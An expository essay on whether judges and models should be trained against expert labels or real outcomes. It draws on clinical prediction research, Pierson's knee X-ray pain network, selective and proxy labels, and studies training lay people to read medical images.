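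Ganzach suggests that psychologists learned to look for signs of psychosis and neglect signs of its absence because their clinical training emphasized severe illness. The rating scale may have contributed, since they used it to rate how psychotic each patient was rather than how neurotic.

Professional experience doesn't seem to correct errors like this. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that few clinical psychologists check their diagnoses against what happens to their clients years later. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and found that, after allowing for differences between the tasks, experts applied their rules more consistently than novices, but their weights were no closer to the right ones. In the error model's terms, experience had reduced random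 error but not shared error.

The clinics' diagnoses were also expert judgments, and some had the same fault. Staff had seen the MMPI results before diagnosing 469 of the patients and had not seen them before diagnosing 300, and the records don't show which was true for the other 92. The neurotic dimension predicted the diagnosis at least as well as the psychotic one when staff had not seen the results, but the psychotic dimension was the stronger predictor when they had. Ganzach concludes that staff who saw the test overweighted signs of psychosis just as Meehl's psychologists did, although the two groups of patients also came from different clinics.

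An outcome with this fault makes the experts look more accurate than they are. The typical psychologist's validity was between 0.15 and 0.20 in the three samples where staff had not seen the test, and between 0.20 and 0.43 in the three where they had. The evidence for copying is also weaker in the samples where staff had not seen the test. The copies did better in two of these samples, but did worse by 0.13 to 0.20 in the largest, which had 181 patients.

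Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best psychologist without using the diagnoses, because a model of that psychologist would have been more valid than the average of all 29. He didn't find one, and consistency had no relation to validity. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group average did about as well as the average, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. Selecting by agreement would therefore have excluded the best models along with the worst.

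### When expert weights matter

Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, at first thought that copies succeeded because they kept an expert's sound principles and removed the inconsistency. If so, weights taken from experts should beat random weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that he had thought the question too absurd to check. He then had an assistant build 10,000 models for each of several prediction tasks. Each weight had the right direction, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour, but a random size. On average these models did as well as the copies or better, and Dawes wrote that his earlier explanation had been wrong.

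Dawes (1979) reports the validities in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. "Equal weights" means putting all the cues on the same scale and adding them up. The last column gives the validities for weights fitted to outcomes and then tested on other cases.

| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
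| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last row is about graduate admissions. The cues were an entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, and the outcome was how highly the psychology faculty rated the student a few years later. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with that outcome, while the sum of the three cues had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure is imprecise because it covers only 23 students. The faculty could not rate applicants the committee had rejected, and faculty ratings are expert labels too. But the methods ranked similarly at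 predicting the Illinois students' grades, which are a different kind of outcome.

If random weights predict as well as a model fitted to an expert's judgments, the model's advantage over the expert doesn't show that it has captured the expert's special knowledge. Most of the advantage comes from adding up sensible cues consistently. Experts are still useful for choosing the cues and judging whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and Dawes thinks this is where their skill lies.

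How much the exact weights matter depends on how the cues are correlated. Two judges might each add up two cues that both count in favour of an outcome, with one judge giving double weight to the first cue and the other to the second. If the cues are unrelated, the judges' totals correlate at 0.80, as Dawes notes. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as grades and test scores might, the totals correlate at 0.93 and the choice of weights hardly matters. If the cues correlate at −0.5, the totals correlate at only 0.50.

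Among the patients Meehl's psychologists judged, those who scored high on the psychotic dimension tended to score high on the neurotic one as well (the correlation is 0.51), but the two dimensions count in opposite directions. Given that correlation, and leaving defensiveness aside, totals that weight the two dimensions 5.4 to 1 and 1.3 to 1 correlate at about 0.79. If both dimensions had counted in the same direction, the totals would have correlated at 0.96 and the same mistake in weighting would have done almost no harm. This helps explain why fitting to outcomes brought its clearest gain on this task, since experts' shared errors do the most harm when the evidence conflicts.

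The number of outcomes also matters. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights beat equal weights only with at least 15 to 20 cases per cue. Meehl had 78 patients per scale. The Illinois study had 9 students per cue (90 students and 10 cues), and equal weights won there. A trainer with few outcomes may therefore do better to ask experts whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction, and then weight all the cues equally.

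Copying can still help when outcomes are missing. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the lens model with data from many studies and concluded that copying improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He recommends it even where the outcome is unavailable or vague, because users can be confident of some improvement even if they can't measure it. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviews three studies of companies which found that copies improved production decisions.

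Karelaia and Hogarth's averages follow the same order as the worked example. Judges had a validity of 0.55, copies an estimated 0.64, and the best weighted sums 0.79. Karelaia and Hogarth did not test the copies or the weighted sums on new cases, so those two figures are probably somewhat high. Copying helped less when judges had more expertise or had to extract the cues themselves.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and the models fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models then beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

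### People who learn from outcomes

A regression can learn from outcomes because it uses hundreds of cases at once. Learning from one case at a time is harder. In the worked example, where Re is 0.5, the typical error of a person who applies the best possible weights is still 87% as large as that of a person who always gives the average answer, since √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87. One result is therefore very weak evidence about whether a rule is good. A learner who changes the rule after every miss also becomes less consistent, which lowers Rs.

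Psychologists have studied learning from outcomes in experiments where people predict a number from several cues and then see the correct answer. Hammond, Summers and Deane reported in 1973 that this feedback can hinder learning when outcomes are uncertain. Karelaia and Hogarth cite this result in their own analysis of 163 learning tasks. Learners' validity rose by an average of 0.18 over about a hundred trials, but learners who received no feedback improved too. After adjusting for starting level and the features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that seeing outcomes had contributed to the improvement.

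Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome works better. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, describes how a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided the richer kinds of feedback into three. Task information is about how the cues relate to the outcome, cognitive information is about how the learners have been using the cues, and functional validity information is about how the two compare. The review found that people learned more from task information than from cognitive information. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, by Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, reports that a 1992 experiment identified task information as the necessary part.

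Noise is only one obstacle to learning from outcomes. Adelman (1981) gave people a task whose outcomes were perfectly predictable but whose content gave no hint of how the cues related to the outcomes. Those who received the richer feedback still did better than those who saw only outcomes.

The evidence is less clear for yes/no cues and outcomes. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, an Oregon Research Institute study, gave 972 people 300 trials each and gave some of them information beyond the outcomes. No type of feedback helped, and most types lowered performance. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) offer an explanation in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*. In their three experiments, extra feedback could help if it let people work out the direction of each cue. This fits Dawes's results, since a judge who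 has the directions right and adds the cues consistently already achieves most of the available validity.

Trainers who have outcomes should therefore first analyse the whole set to find which features predict the outcome and in which direction, then teach lay raters those findings and keep some cases back to test them. Raters learn poorly from seeing cases one at a time, each followed by its result, when the results are noisy. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory exercises with a few numerical cues, so this advice is less certain for raters judging an essay or a photograph.

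Instruction about the cues also has to be based on outcomes. One of Meehl's psychologists could have given a clear lesson on reading an MMPI profile, and it would have looked like task information. But it would have taught trainees to neglect the neurotic scales, probably faster than practice on expert-labeled examples would have.

People who know a good rule don't always follow it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a 1968 study in which Goldberg gave experts a simple formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, and their judgments were still less valid than the formula. In a later experiment, people guessed which baseball players had won an award after learning that a rule based on team standings was right 70% of the time. Those who knew little about baseball did better than those who knew a lot, apparently because they used the rule more often. Both groups would have done better by following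 it every time. The few studies that have tested this suggest that lay raters may sometimes use a rule better than experts do.

In many tasks, a model can do the weighting for people. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. Lay raters could likewise record what they see and leave the overall verdict to a model fitted to outcomes.

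## Knee X-rays scored against patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

The outcome in Meehl's study was a clinic's diagnosis, which was partly an expert judgment. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues used patients' own reports of pain as the outcome, which involved no expert judgment. They trained a neural network to predict those reports from knee X-rays, then compared its scores with the grades radiologists had given the same knees.

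### A gap in pain that the grades did not explain

Osteoarthritis is a disease in which the cartilage and bone of a joint break down. Radiologists rate its severity in the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed in the 1950s on white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients, and most of the difference remains when researchers compare knees with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from factors outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, in which case psychological and social support would help more than surgery. The other is that the grade misses painful damage inside the knee.

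Pierson and colleagues used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a federally funded study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Their sample included 4,172 patients, some of whom had X-rays at up to five visits over four years. Patients also filled in a survey about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, which was used to score each knee from 0 to 100. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Black patients were in severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for the whole sample.

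The researchers trained the network on 2,877 of the patients and tested it on the other 1,295. Its only input was the X-ray. To see how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity explained, they modeled pain as a function of both race and severity, which gives the gap between Black and other patients with the same severity score. They also converted each of the five grades into the pain score that best matched it, so that the grades would not do worse just because they weren't designed to predict pain.

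| | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in pain explained (R²) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Racial gap left, out of 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Share of racial gap accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Share of income gap accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Share of education gap accounted for | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the share of the racial gap that each measure accounted for don't overlap (3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network). Other expert readings did no better than the grade. Radiologists' ratings of how far the joint space had narrowed accounted for 6% of the racial gap. For the 22% of observations that had MRI scans, radiologists' readings of the scans accounted for 2%, while the network's score, from the X-ray alone, accounted for 52%.

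### Why this is a blind spot and not just noise

Goldberg's copies beat the psychologists by being more consistent, but consistency is unlikely to explain why the network beat the radiologists. To check their methods, Pierson and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict the grade, and its predictions explained 87% of the variance in grades. No model can predict random error, so random error makes up at most 13% of that variance. Removing all of it would raise the grade's R² for pain from 0.10 to about 0.115 (0.10 divided by 0.87), well short of the 0.16 achieved by the network trained on pain.

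The network might also have found better weights for signs that radiologists already record, as the model fitted to diagnoses did in Goldberg's data. Pierson and colleagues tested this by adding the grade and 18 other recorded features, such as bone spurs, to the analysis, and the network's score predicted pain as strongly as before. This check is weaker for the healthiest patients, because radiologists had recorded most of these features only for people who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the analysis counted the missing features as absent in everyone else.

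The X-rays most likely contain signs of painful damage that the scale leaves out. If so, radiologists who use the scale share an error, and an evaluator trained to match them would repeat it, whether it was the grade-trained network or a lay person learning to read scans from radiologists' answers. When the researchers sorted the pain network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, the groups matched the radiologists' grades for only 49% of knees. A trainer who selected networks for agreement with radiologists would have rejected the one that better predicted pain.

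The grade measures visible joint damage, not pain, so radiologists who assign it correctly have made no error. But a correctly assigned grade can still mislead researchers and doctors. Researchers had used it to conclude that Black patients' extra pain came from outside the knee, and that inference fails if the grade misses some of the damage. Patients with higher grades are also more likely to get surgery, so in practice the grade helps determine whose pain doctors treat as a knee problem.

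### What else the network could have picked up

A network can predict pain from an X-ray without detecting any damage if it finds something else in the image that correlates with pain. Researchers at Dartmouth Health showed a similar effect with the same collection of X-rays, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. According to Dartmouth Health, they trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports scores of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knees don't show whether someone eats beans, so the models relied on confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment, which can vary with where patients live and what they eat.

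Pierson and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem. When they adjusted for recruitment site, visit, age, sex, body mass index, past injuries, smoking, drinking and several other factors, the coefficient linking the network's score to pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77. They also retrained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn. The network's average R² was 0.13, against 0.10 for the grade, and it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, against 7% for the grade. Quirks of a single site therefore can't explain most of the result. But all five sites belong to one study with one imaging protocol, and the researchers say their findings still need testing in independent populations.

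Race is a harder confounder to rule out. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes the discovery that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans with high accuracy. If the pain network could also recognise race, it could have predicted more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong with their knees. Pierson and colleagues showed that its score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and that it beat the grade within each racial, income and education group they examined, so the network had learned more than race. However, a score that combined real signs of damage with a fixed increase in predicted pain for Black patients would pass both tests, and that increase would count toward the 43%.

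Pierson and colleagues also removed every Black patient from the training set and compared the resulting network with five others trained on equally large but diverse sets. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, and the diverse ones for 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers conclude that diverse training data helps a network learn signs of damage that matter for underserved patients. Their experiment also gives a lower estimate of how much of the gap a network can account for without relying on race. The network trained without Black patients couldn't have learned to associate being Black with pain, but it still accounted for about 21% of the gap (2.3 × 9%). Some of the difference between 21% and 43% could come from recognising race.

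Among patients with the same pain at the first visit, those whose score from the network was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Radiologists' grades of their knees also worsened by 0.07 standard deviations more. This second effect is small, but the way patients report pain can't easily explain it, because radiologists assign the grades.

### Eligibility for surgery, and what remains unknown

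To see how the choice of measure might affect patients, Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for replacement if it is in severe pain and has a grade of at least 3. They swapped the grade for the network's score, keeping the number of knees classed as severe the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share in severe pain that didn't qualify fell from 51% to 40%. Eligibility rose less for lower-income patients, from 10% to 13%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as its main example because the researchers built an algorithm to remedy a disparity, whereas earlier work had used algorithms to detect one.

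The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative. They didn't observe how surgeons decide, and formal guidelines require only some visible damage. More importantly, the network predicts pain before surgery, but a surgeon needs to know how much pain surgery would relieve. Nobody has that data for patients who were never offered the operation.

Neither measure predicts one person's pain well. With an R² of 0.16, the network's typical error is still 92% as large as the error from giving every patient the average score, compared with 95% for the grade. The network can explain so much of the racial gap because race accounts for only about 6% of the variation in pain, by the study's figures. Heat maps show that its predictions depend mostly on the joint itself, but nobody knows which features of the image it uses, so radiologists can't yet add them to their scale.

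Pain scores are also subjective, and people may answer the survey differently. If one group gave worse scores for the same sensation, the training target would contain a systematic error. The network could learn that error only through something visible in the X-ray, such as a sign of race. That possibility is another reason to prefer the lower estimate. Patients are still the best available source on how much their knees hurt.

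Some of the pain is in the knee, though Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021): "The pain is in the knee." More than half of the racial gap remained after the researchers controlled for the network's score. That part could come from stress, from damage that X-rays don't show, or from damage that they show but the network missed.

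### When only some cases have outcomes

Patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative filled in the pain survey regardless of the grade their knees had received. In ordinary practice, experts' decisions often determine which cases have a recorded outcome, as with the courts' records of re-arrest. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department without chest pain. Doctors test 100 of them for a blocked heart artery, choosing those who look ill in ways that the medical record doesn't capture, and find 20 blockages. Another 18 of the 900 patients they send home also have blockages. The true rate is 3.8%, but a model trained only on the test results estimates a 20% risk for such patients. If the trainer instead counts every untested patient as healthy, the model estimates a 2% risk, and the decisions to send those 18 patients home count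 as correct. This second mistake makes the outcome an expert label again, because "healthy" now includes everyone the doctors thought was healthy.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who both worked on the knee study, dealt with this problem in a 2022 study of how emergency doctors test for heart attacks. They trained a model to predict which patients would turn out to need treatment, then compared its predictions with whom the doctors had tested. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test many whose risk was predictably high. The untested high-risk patients may have looked well in person, and there were no test results to show whether they needed treatment. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to these patients afterwards, and found serious heart problems and deaths among them. They also compared shifts on which doctors tested more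 patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. This comparison, which works because patients don't choose who is on duty, supported the same conclusion.

The doctors made mistakes similar to those of Meehl's psychologists. They gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain, and their idea of risk was too simple.

Comparing shifts works only if some doctors test the kind of patient in question. The standard statistical correction has the same limit. It gives more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones, so a patient who had a 10% chance of a test counts ten times. A patient with no chance of a test would need infinite weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give an example from the courts. Defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before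 trial, so there may be no record of how they behave when released.

### When the outcome measures the wrong thing

Even a complete record can mislead if it contains a proxy instead of the outcome itself. American health systems have used algorithms to pick patients for programs that give extra help with complex conditions. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such algorithm, which predicted the cost of each patient's care on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. That is broadly true, but Black patients in the United States often receive less care than equally sick white patients, so their care costs less.

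Two patients can have the same diabetes and heart disease, but one has trouble getting appointments and is billed $4,000 a year while the other is billed $8,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the patient with the higher bills as far more in need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score from such a model. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

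Two studies with some of the same authors thus came to opposite conclusions about using an outcome as the training target. Training on reported pain exposed an expert error that disadvantaged Black patients, while training on cost introduced an error that also disadvantaged them. The results differed because pain is closer than cost to what matters. Relieving pain is part of the purpose of knee treatment, whereas cost also reflects a patient's access to care.

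Decisions can also change the outcome that a trainer later uses to judge them. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling someone in a treatment program can raise their costs while improving their health. In an emergency department, a nurse may rightly move a patient to the front of the queue, and the patient may then recover quickly and go home. If the trainer uses hospital admission as the outcome, the nurse's decision looks like a false alarm.

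### Using experts where they agree and outcomes elsewhere

Child-abuse hotlines have all of these problems. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which of about 15,000 calls a year to investigate. To help them, a model predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. That outcome exists only for calls that workers chose to investigate. It also leaves out children in danger whom the county can protect without separating the family.

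In 2018, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed filling in missing outcomes with experts' decisions, but only where experts are nearly unanimous. They fitted a model to the workers' past decisions. If it gave a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, they recorded the call as a case with no removal. All other labels came from actual outcomes. On the county's real data, this did not change overall accuracy, probably because workers rejected few kinds of call that consistently. It helped on partly artificial data, but the researchers had built those data so that the workers' confident rejections were always right.

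*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to proxy outcomes. An organisation usually has only one expert's decision per case, so the method estimates agreement between experts instead of measuring it directly.

1. Fit a model to past decisions, and find the cases where it predicts the expert's decision with at least 95% confidence.
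2. For each of those cases, calculate how much the prediction would change if each expert's past decisions counted for slightly more or less.
3. Drop cases where the prediction depends on only a few experts or where experts pull it in different directions. Without this step, the habits of one worker who handles most night calls could look like a consensus.
4. On the cases that remain, use the expert's decision as the label, even if a recorded outcome contradicts it. Use the recorded outcome everywhere else.
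5. Train the final model on the combined labels.

The combined labels improve on outcomes alone if, when experts agree, they are right more often than the recorded outcomes are. The researchers tested the method on real emergency-department records with 20 simulated triage experts. In the test, patients counted as needing priority if they would later be admitted to hospital, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the recorded outcome covered only admission. The table uses the same accuracy scale as the beer and beans models.

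| How the simulated experts err | Trained on outcomes | Trained on expert decisions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They guess on one hard group and are right elsewhere | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

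In the first three rows, the method extracted useful knowledge from experts whose decisions alone were a poor training target. On the hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues also report a significant gain in precision for high-risk cases that the removal outcome does not capture.

The method filters out errors that some experts avoid, but it copies errors that all of them consistently make. When experts turn away 80% of the women who need help, their decisions are too mixed to reach the 95% threshold, so the bias mostly stays out of the labels. In the last row, where every expert turns away every woman, the method treats the pattern as expertise and includes it in the labels.

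De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that records of decisions can't show whether a consistent belief is correct. They suggest checking whether the combined labels change how often the model selects one group relative to another. In their simulations, the gap between women and men moved by 0.10 to 0.21 where the method handled the bias and by 0.59 where it failed. A large shift is only a warning, since correcting a bad proxy such as cost should also change who gets selected. The check also requires someone to suspect in advance that a particular group is affected, so it could easily miss a blind spot about a type of bone damage.

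This method could have undone Pierson's result if applied to the knee data. Radiologists' grades are highly predictable from the X-ray, so consistent low grades would have replaced many patients' reports of severe pain. Pierson and colleagues instead trained their network to predict both pain and 19 features that radiologists record, including the grade, but chose the final version by its error on pain alone. The radiologists' labels helped the network focus on medically meaningful parts of the image but did not replace any patient's report. This is close to Dawes's division of labour, in which experts pick the cues and the weights come from outcome data.

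A trainer who wants to rely on consistent experts can also check them directly by collecting outcomes for a random sample of the cases they would confidently dismiss. In the example of the 900 people sent home from the emergency department, testing 200 at random would find about four blocked arteries.

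## Lay people taught to read medical images

People learn from one image at a time, whereas Pierson's network could learn from thousands of X-rays at once. Karelaia and Hogarth found that learning case by case works badly when outcomes are noisy. Some medical images give a much cleaner signal than a personality test. A hip is either broken or not, a surgeon can confirm the break, and it usually shows on the X-ray. Several research teams have used images of this kind to train people who had never read one. Their studies are the closest experimental evidence on training lay raters, but they took the "correct" answers they used as feedback from very different sources.

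### Hip fractures and mammograms

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) taught students in Melbourne to spot hip fractures without explaining any rules (*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*). A student looked at an X-ray of one hip and pressed a key for "fracture" or "no fracture". After a wrong answer, the image reappeared, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one. All the X-rays came from emergency patients whose fractures were confirmed in surgery. The researchers cut each X-ray in two and used the patient's other hip as the healthy example, so the "no fracture" answers were not confirmed by surgery and rest on the reasonable assumption that the other hip was sound.

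The 142 students took part in six experiments of 200 to 1,280 training trials each. They started at about 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and those who saw more images generally did better. But the average student never caught up with first- and second-year radiology residents, even after 1,280 trials. The study's best-known result, that students can match board-certified radiologists in under an hour, applies only to the top five students in each experiment. Chen and colleagues picked them on the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so luck in the first half didn't inflate their scores. The researchers estimate that such students need 1,037 images to match the residents and 1,121, or about 52 minutes, to match the radiologists. The benchmark is rough because it comes from five residents and five radiologists. To repeat the result, a trainer has to select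 people as well as train them, and selecting them requires test items with trustworthy answers.

In one comparison, showing students 320 images twice worked as well as showing them 640 different images once. In another, students trained only on hard images did worse on the final test than students who had seen 200 ordinary images. There were 62 hard images, each shown four times, and earlier students had classified them correctly between 5% and 75% of the time.

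The second result suggests that training evaluators only on the cases they get wrong may not correct a blind spot. In many of the hard images, a usually reliable sign was probably misleading, and students who saw only these images had little chance to learn the usual rule. The small number of different images may also have contributed, although repetition did no harm in the larger set.

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, gave people even less help. Fourteen adults with no medical training judged whether mammograms showed cancer and heard a sound only when they were right. The images came from a public database that records whether each one turned out to show cancer. For the cancer-free half, Hegdé chose images that had looked suspicious enough for doctors to call the patient back but proved benign.

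This choice makes the study more relevant to the question of which target to train on, because a trainee corrected to match the doctors' decision to recall the patient would have learned to flag the benign images too. Feedback on the final answer taught people to tell these false alarms from cancers. This doesn't show that they became better than radiologists. Radiologists recall a patient to find out more, not because they have diagnosed cancer. Hegdé didn't test radiologists on the same images, and radiologists had already located every cancer in the set.

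All 14 people in the results learned the task, partly because the study trained each of them until they reached a set level and excluded three others who dropped out before reaching it. The level was catching about 75% of cancers with about 25% false alarms, or an equally good balance of the two, in three consecutive blocks of images. Reaching it took about 1,200 images on average. The improvement held on 48 images not used in training, but the cancers were all lumps or specks of calcium, which are relatively easy to see.

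Eleven other people also saw the radiologist's outline of the suspicious area after each answer. They needed 14.9 blocks of training on average, compared with 24.7 for the group that didn't see it. Hegdé didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and the second group had a much sharper screen, so the outline may not explain the whole difference. If the outline does help, trainers can use the outcome to decide whether an answer is right and the expert to show where to look.

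### One lecture, scored against an expert and against biopsies

*Narrow Band Imaging by Novice Raters After Short Training* (Zotti, Rupel and colleagues, 2026), a small study from Trieste, is the only one here that compared the same trainees' grades with both biopsy results and the grades of one experienced specialist. Ten dental students attended a two-hour lecture on an expert classification of mouth lesions. The classification runs from 0 (normal or harmless) to 4 (invasive cancer) and relies on the shape of tiny blood vessels, which show up under blue and green light. The students then graded photographs of 90 lesions, and graded them again four weeks later. They had no practice cases or feedback.

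The study reports agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who each say "yes" at random 80% of the time will agree on 68% of cases. If two real raters who say "yes" equally often agree on 84%, their kappa is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%. Zotti and colleagues used a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses, so a grade one step away from the reference received three-quarters credit.

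The students' agreement was very low with both the biopsies (average kappa 0.080 in the first session and 0.093 in the second) and the specialist (0.170 and 0.127). They matched the biopsy grade exactly on about 20% of lesions, the rate expected from picking one of the five grades at random. They would have matched 42% by calling every lesion normal.

The students agreed slightly better with the specialist than with the biopsies, as one would expect if the lecture had passed on an expert's way of reading images, mistakes included. But the gap in kappa shrank from 0.09 to 0.03 between sessions, and kappa also depends on how often each grade appears in the reference labels. The paper doesn't report how well the specialist agreed with the biopsies, but it gives percentages for the students' disagreements by grade, from which one can calculate how many lesions the specialist assigned to each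 grade.

| Grade | Biopsy | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal or harmless) | 38 | 55 |
| 1 (mild) | 17 | 8 |
| 2 (moderate) | 5 | 12 |
| 3 (severe) | 7 | 3 |
| 4 (invasive cancer) | 23 | 12 |

These totals alone imply that the specialist differed from the biopsy on at least 24 of the 90 lesions and graded at least 11 of the 23 invasive cancers too low. In the first session, the students gave the top grade to 43% of the lesions that the specialist had graded that way, but to only 24% of the cancers found by biopsy. They may well have missed the same cancers as the specialist.

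That could mean they had picked up a blind spot. It could also mean that some invasive cancers don't show the expected vessel pattern in a photograph, in which case nobody could grade them correctly by this method. The study has no grades from before the lecture or from a second group that learned from biopsy results, either of which would help separate these explanations.

### Learning from specialists' arguments

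Google's researchers instead wanted to get less specialised eye-care workers to label images the way top specialists do. For *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), they had ten certified eye-care professionals check photographs of the retina for four diseases. Three retina specialists produced the answer key without using patients' outcomes. They labelled each image separately, then discussed their disagreements in writing until they were unanimous or had gone through 15 rounds of review.

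The specialists had at first disagreed on all 72 images in the study. The 36 training images and 36 test images were paired so that both images in a pair had caused disagreement for the same reason. After the training images, one group of professionals saw which of their answers differed from the key. The other group saw this and also read the specialists' discussion.

Reading the discussion helped people understand the key. They strongly agreed that they could explain the reasoning behind it to a colleague in 49% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 17.5% for the other group. They also more often planned to change how they label images. But their accuracy improved more than the other group's for only one disease, a blocked retinal artery (10.6 percentage points compared with 1.7). With four diseases tested at the usual 5% level, there is nearly a one in five chance of finding at least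 one significant difference even if the discussions had no effect.

In this study, "accuracy" means agreement with the three specialists. One participant doubted that a sign of damage was as prominent as the specialists thought, but promised to look for it more closely in future. Any resulting increase in agreement would have counted as greater accuracy, whether or not the specialists were right.

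People who read the discussions also became less confident than the other group and rated the test images as harder, which the researchers hadn't predicted. This may be an advantage, because trainees who read the specialists' argument can see that the answer was in doubt, whereas with a bare answer key, a case that split three specialists looks the same as an obvious one.

### Crowds scored on gold items

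DiagnosUs, an app from Centaur Labs, mixes gold items into a stream of unlabeled images, immediately shows raters whether they got each gold item right, and pays prizes to those who do best on them. Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, used the app to collect 144,383 opinions on which of seven types of skin lesion a photograph showed. The crowd's most common answer was correct for 78.1% of images. In an earlier study, dermatologists with at least ten years' experience had averaged 74.7%.

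*Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024), a reanalysis of the same contest, reports that 57% of the raters were medical students and only 10% said they had no medical experience, so they were not quite lay people. Individual raters averaged 43% on the test images, below the 60% they would have scored by calling every image an ordinary mole. A vote among eight raters was enough to match a dermatologist. Counting only the seven raters per image with the best record on gold items raised accuracy to 80.3%.

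It is less clear whether this crowd beat individual experts when judged against biopsy results. Biopsies confirmed every malignant label, but malignant and precancerous lesions made up only about a fifth of the test images. The labels for benign lesions came from biopsies, microscopy, follow-up visits or expert consensus. Where they came from consensus, a crowd answer that repeated the experts' shared mistake counted as correct. The comparison is also between many raters and one dermatologist, and a vote among several dermatologists would probably beat one dermatologist too.

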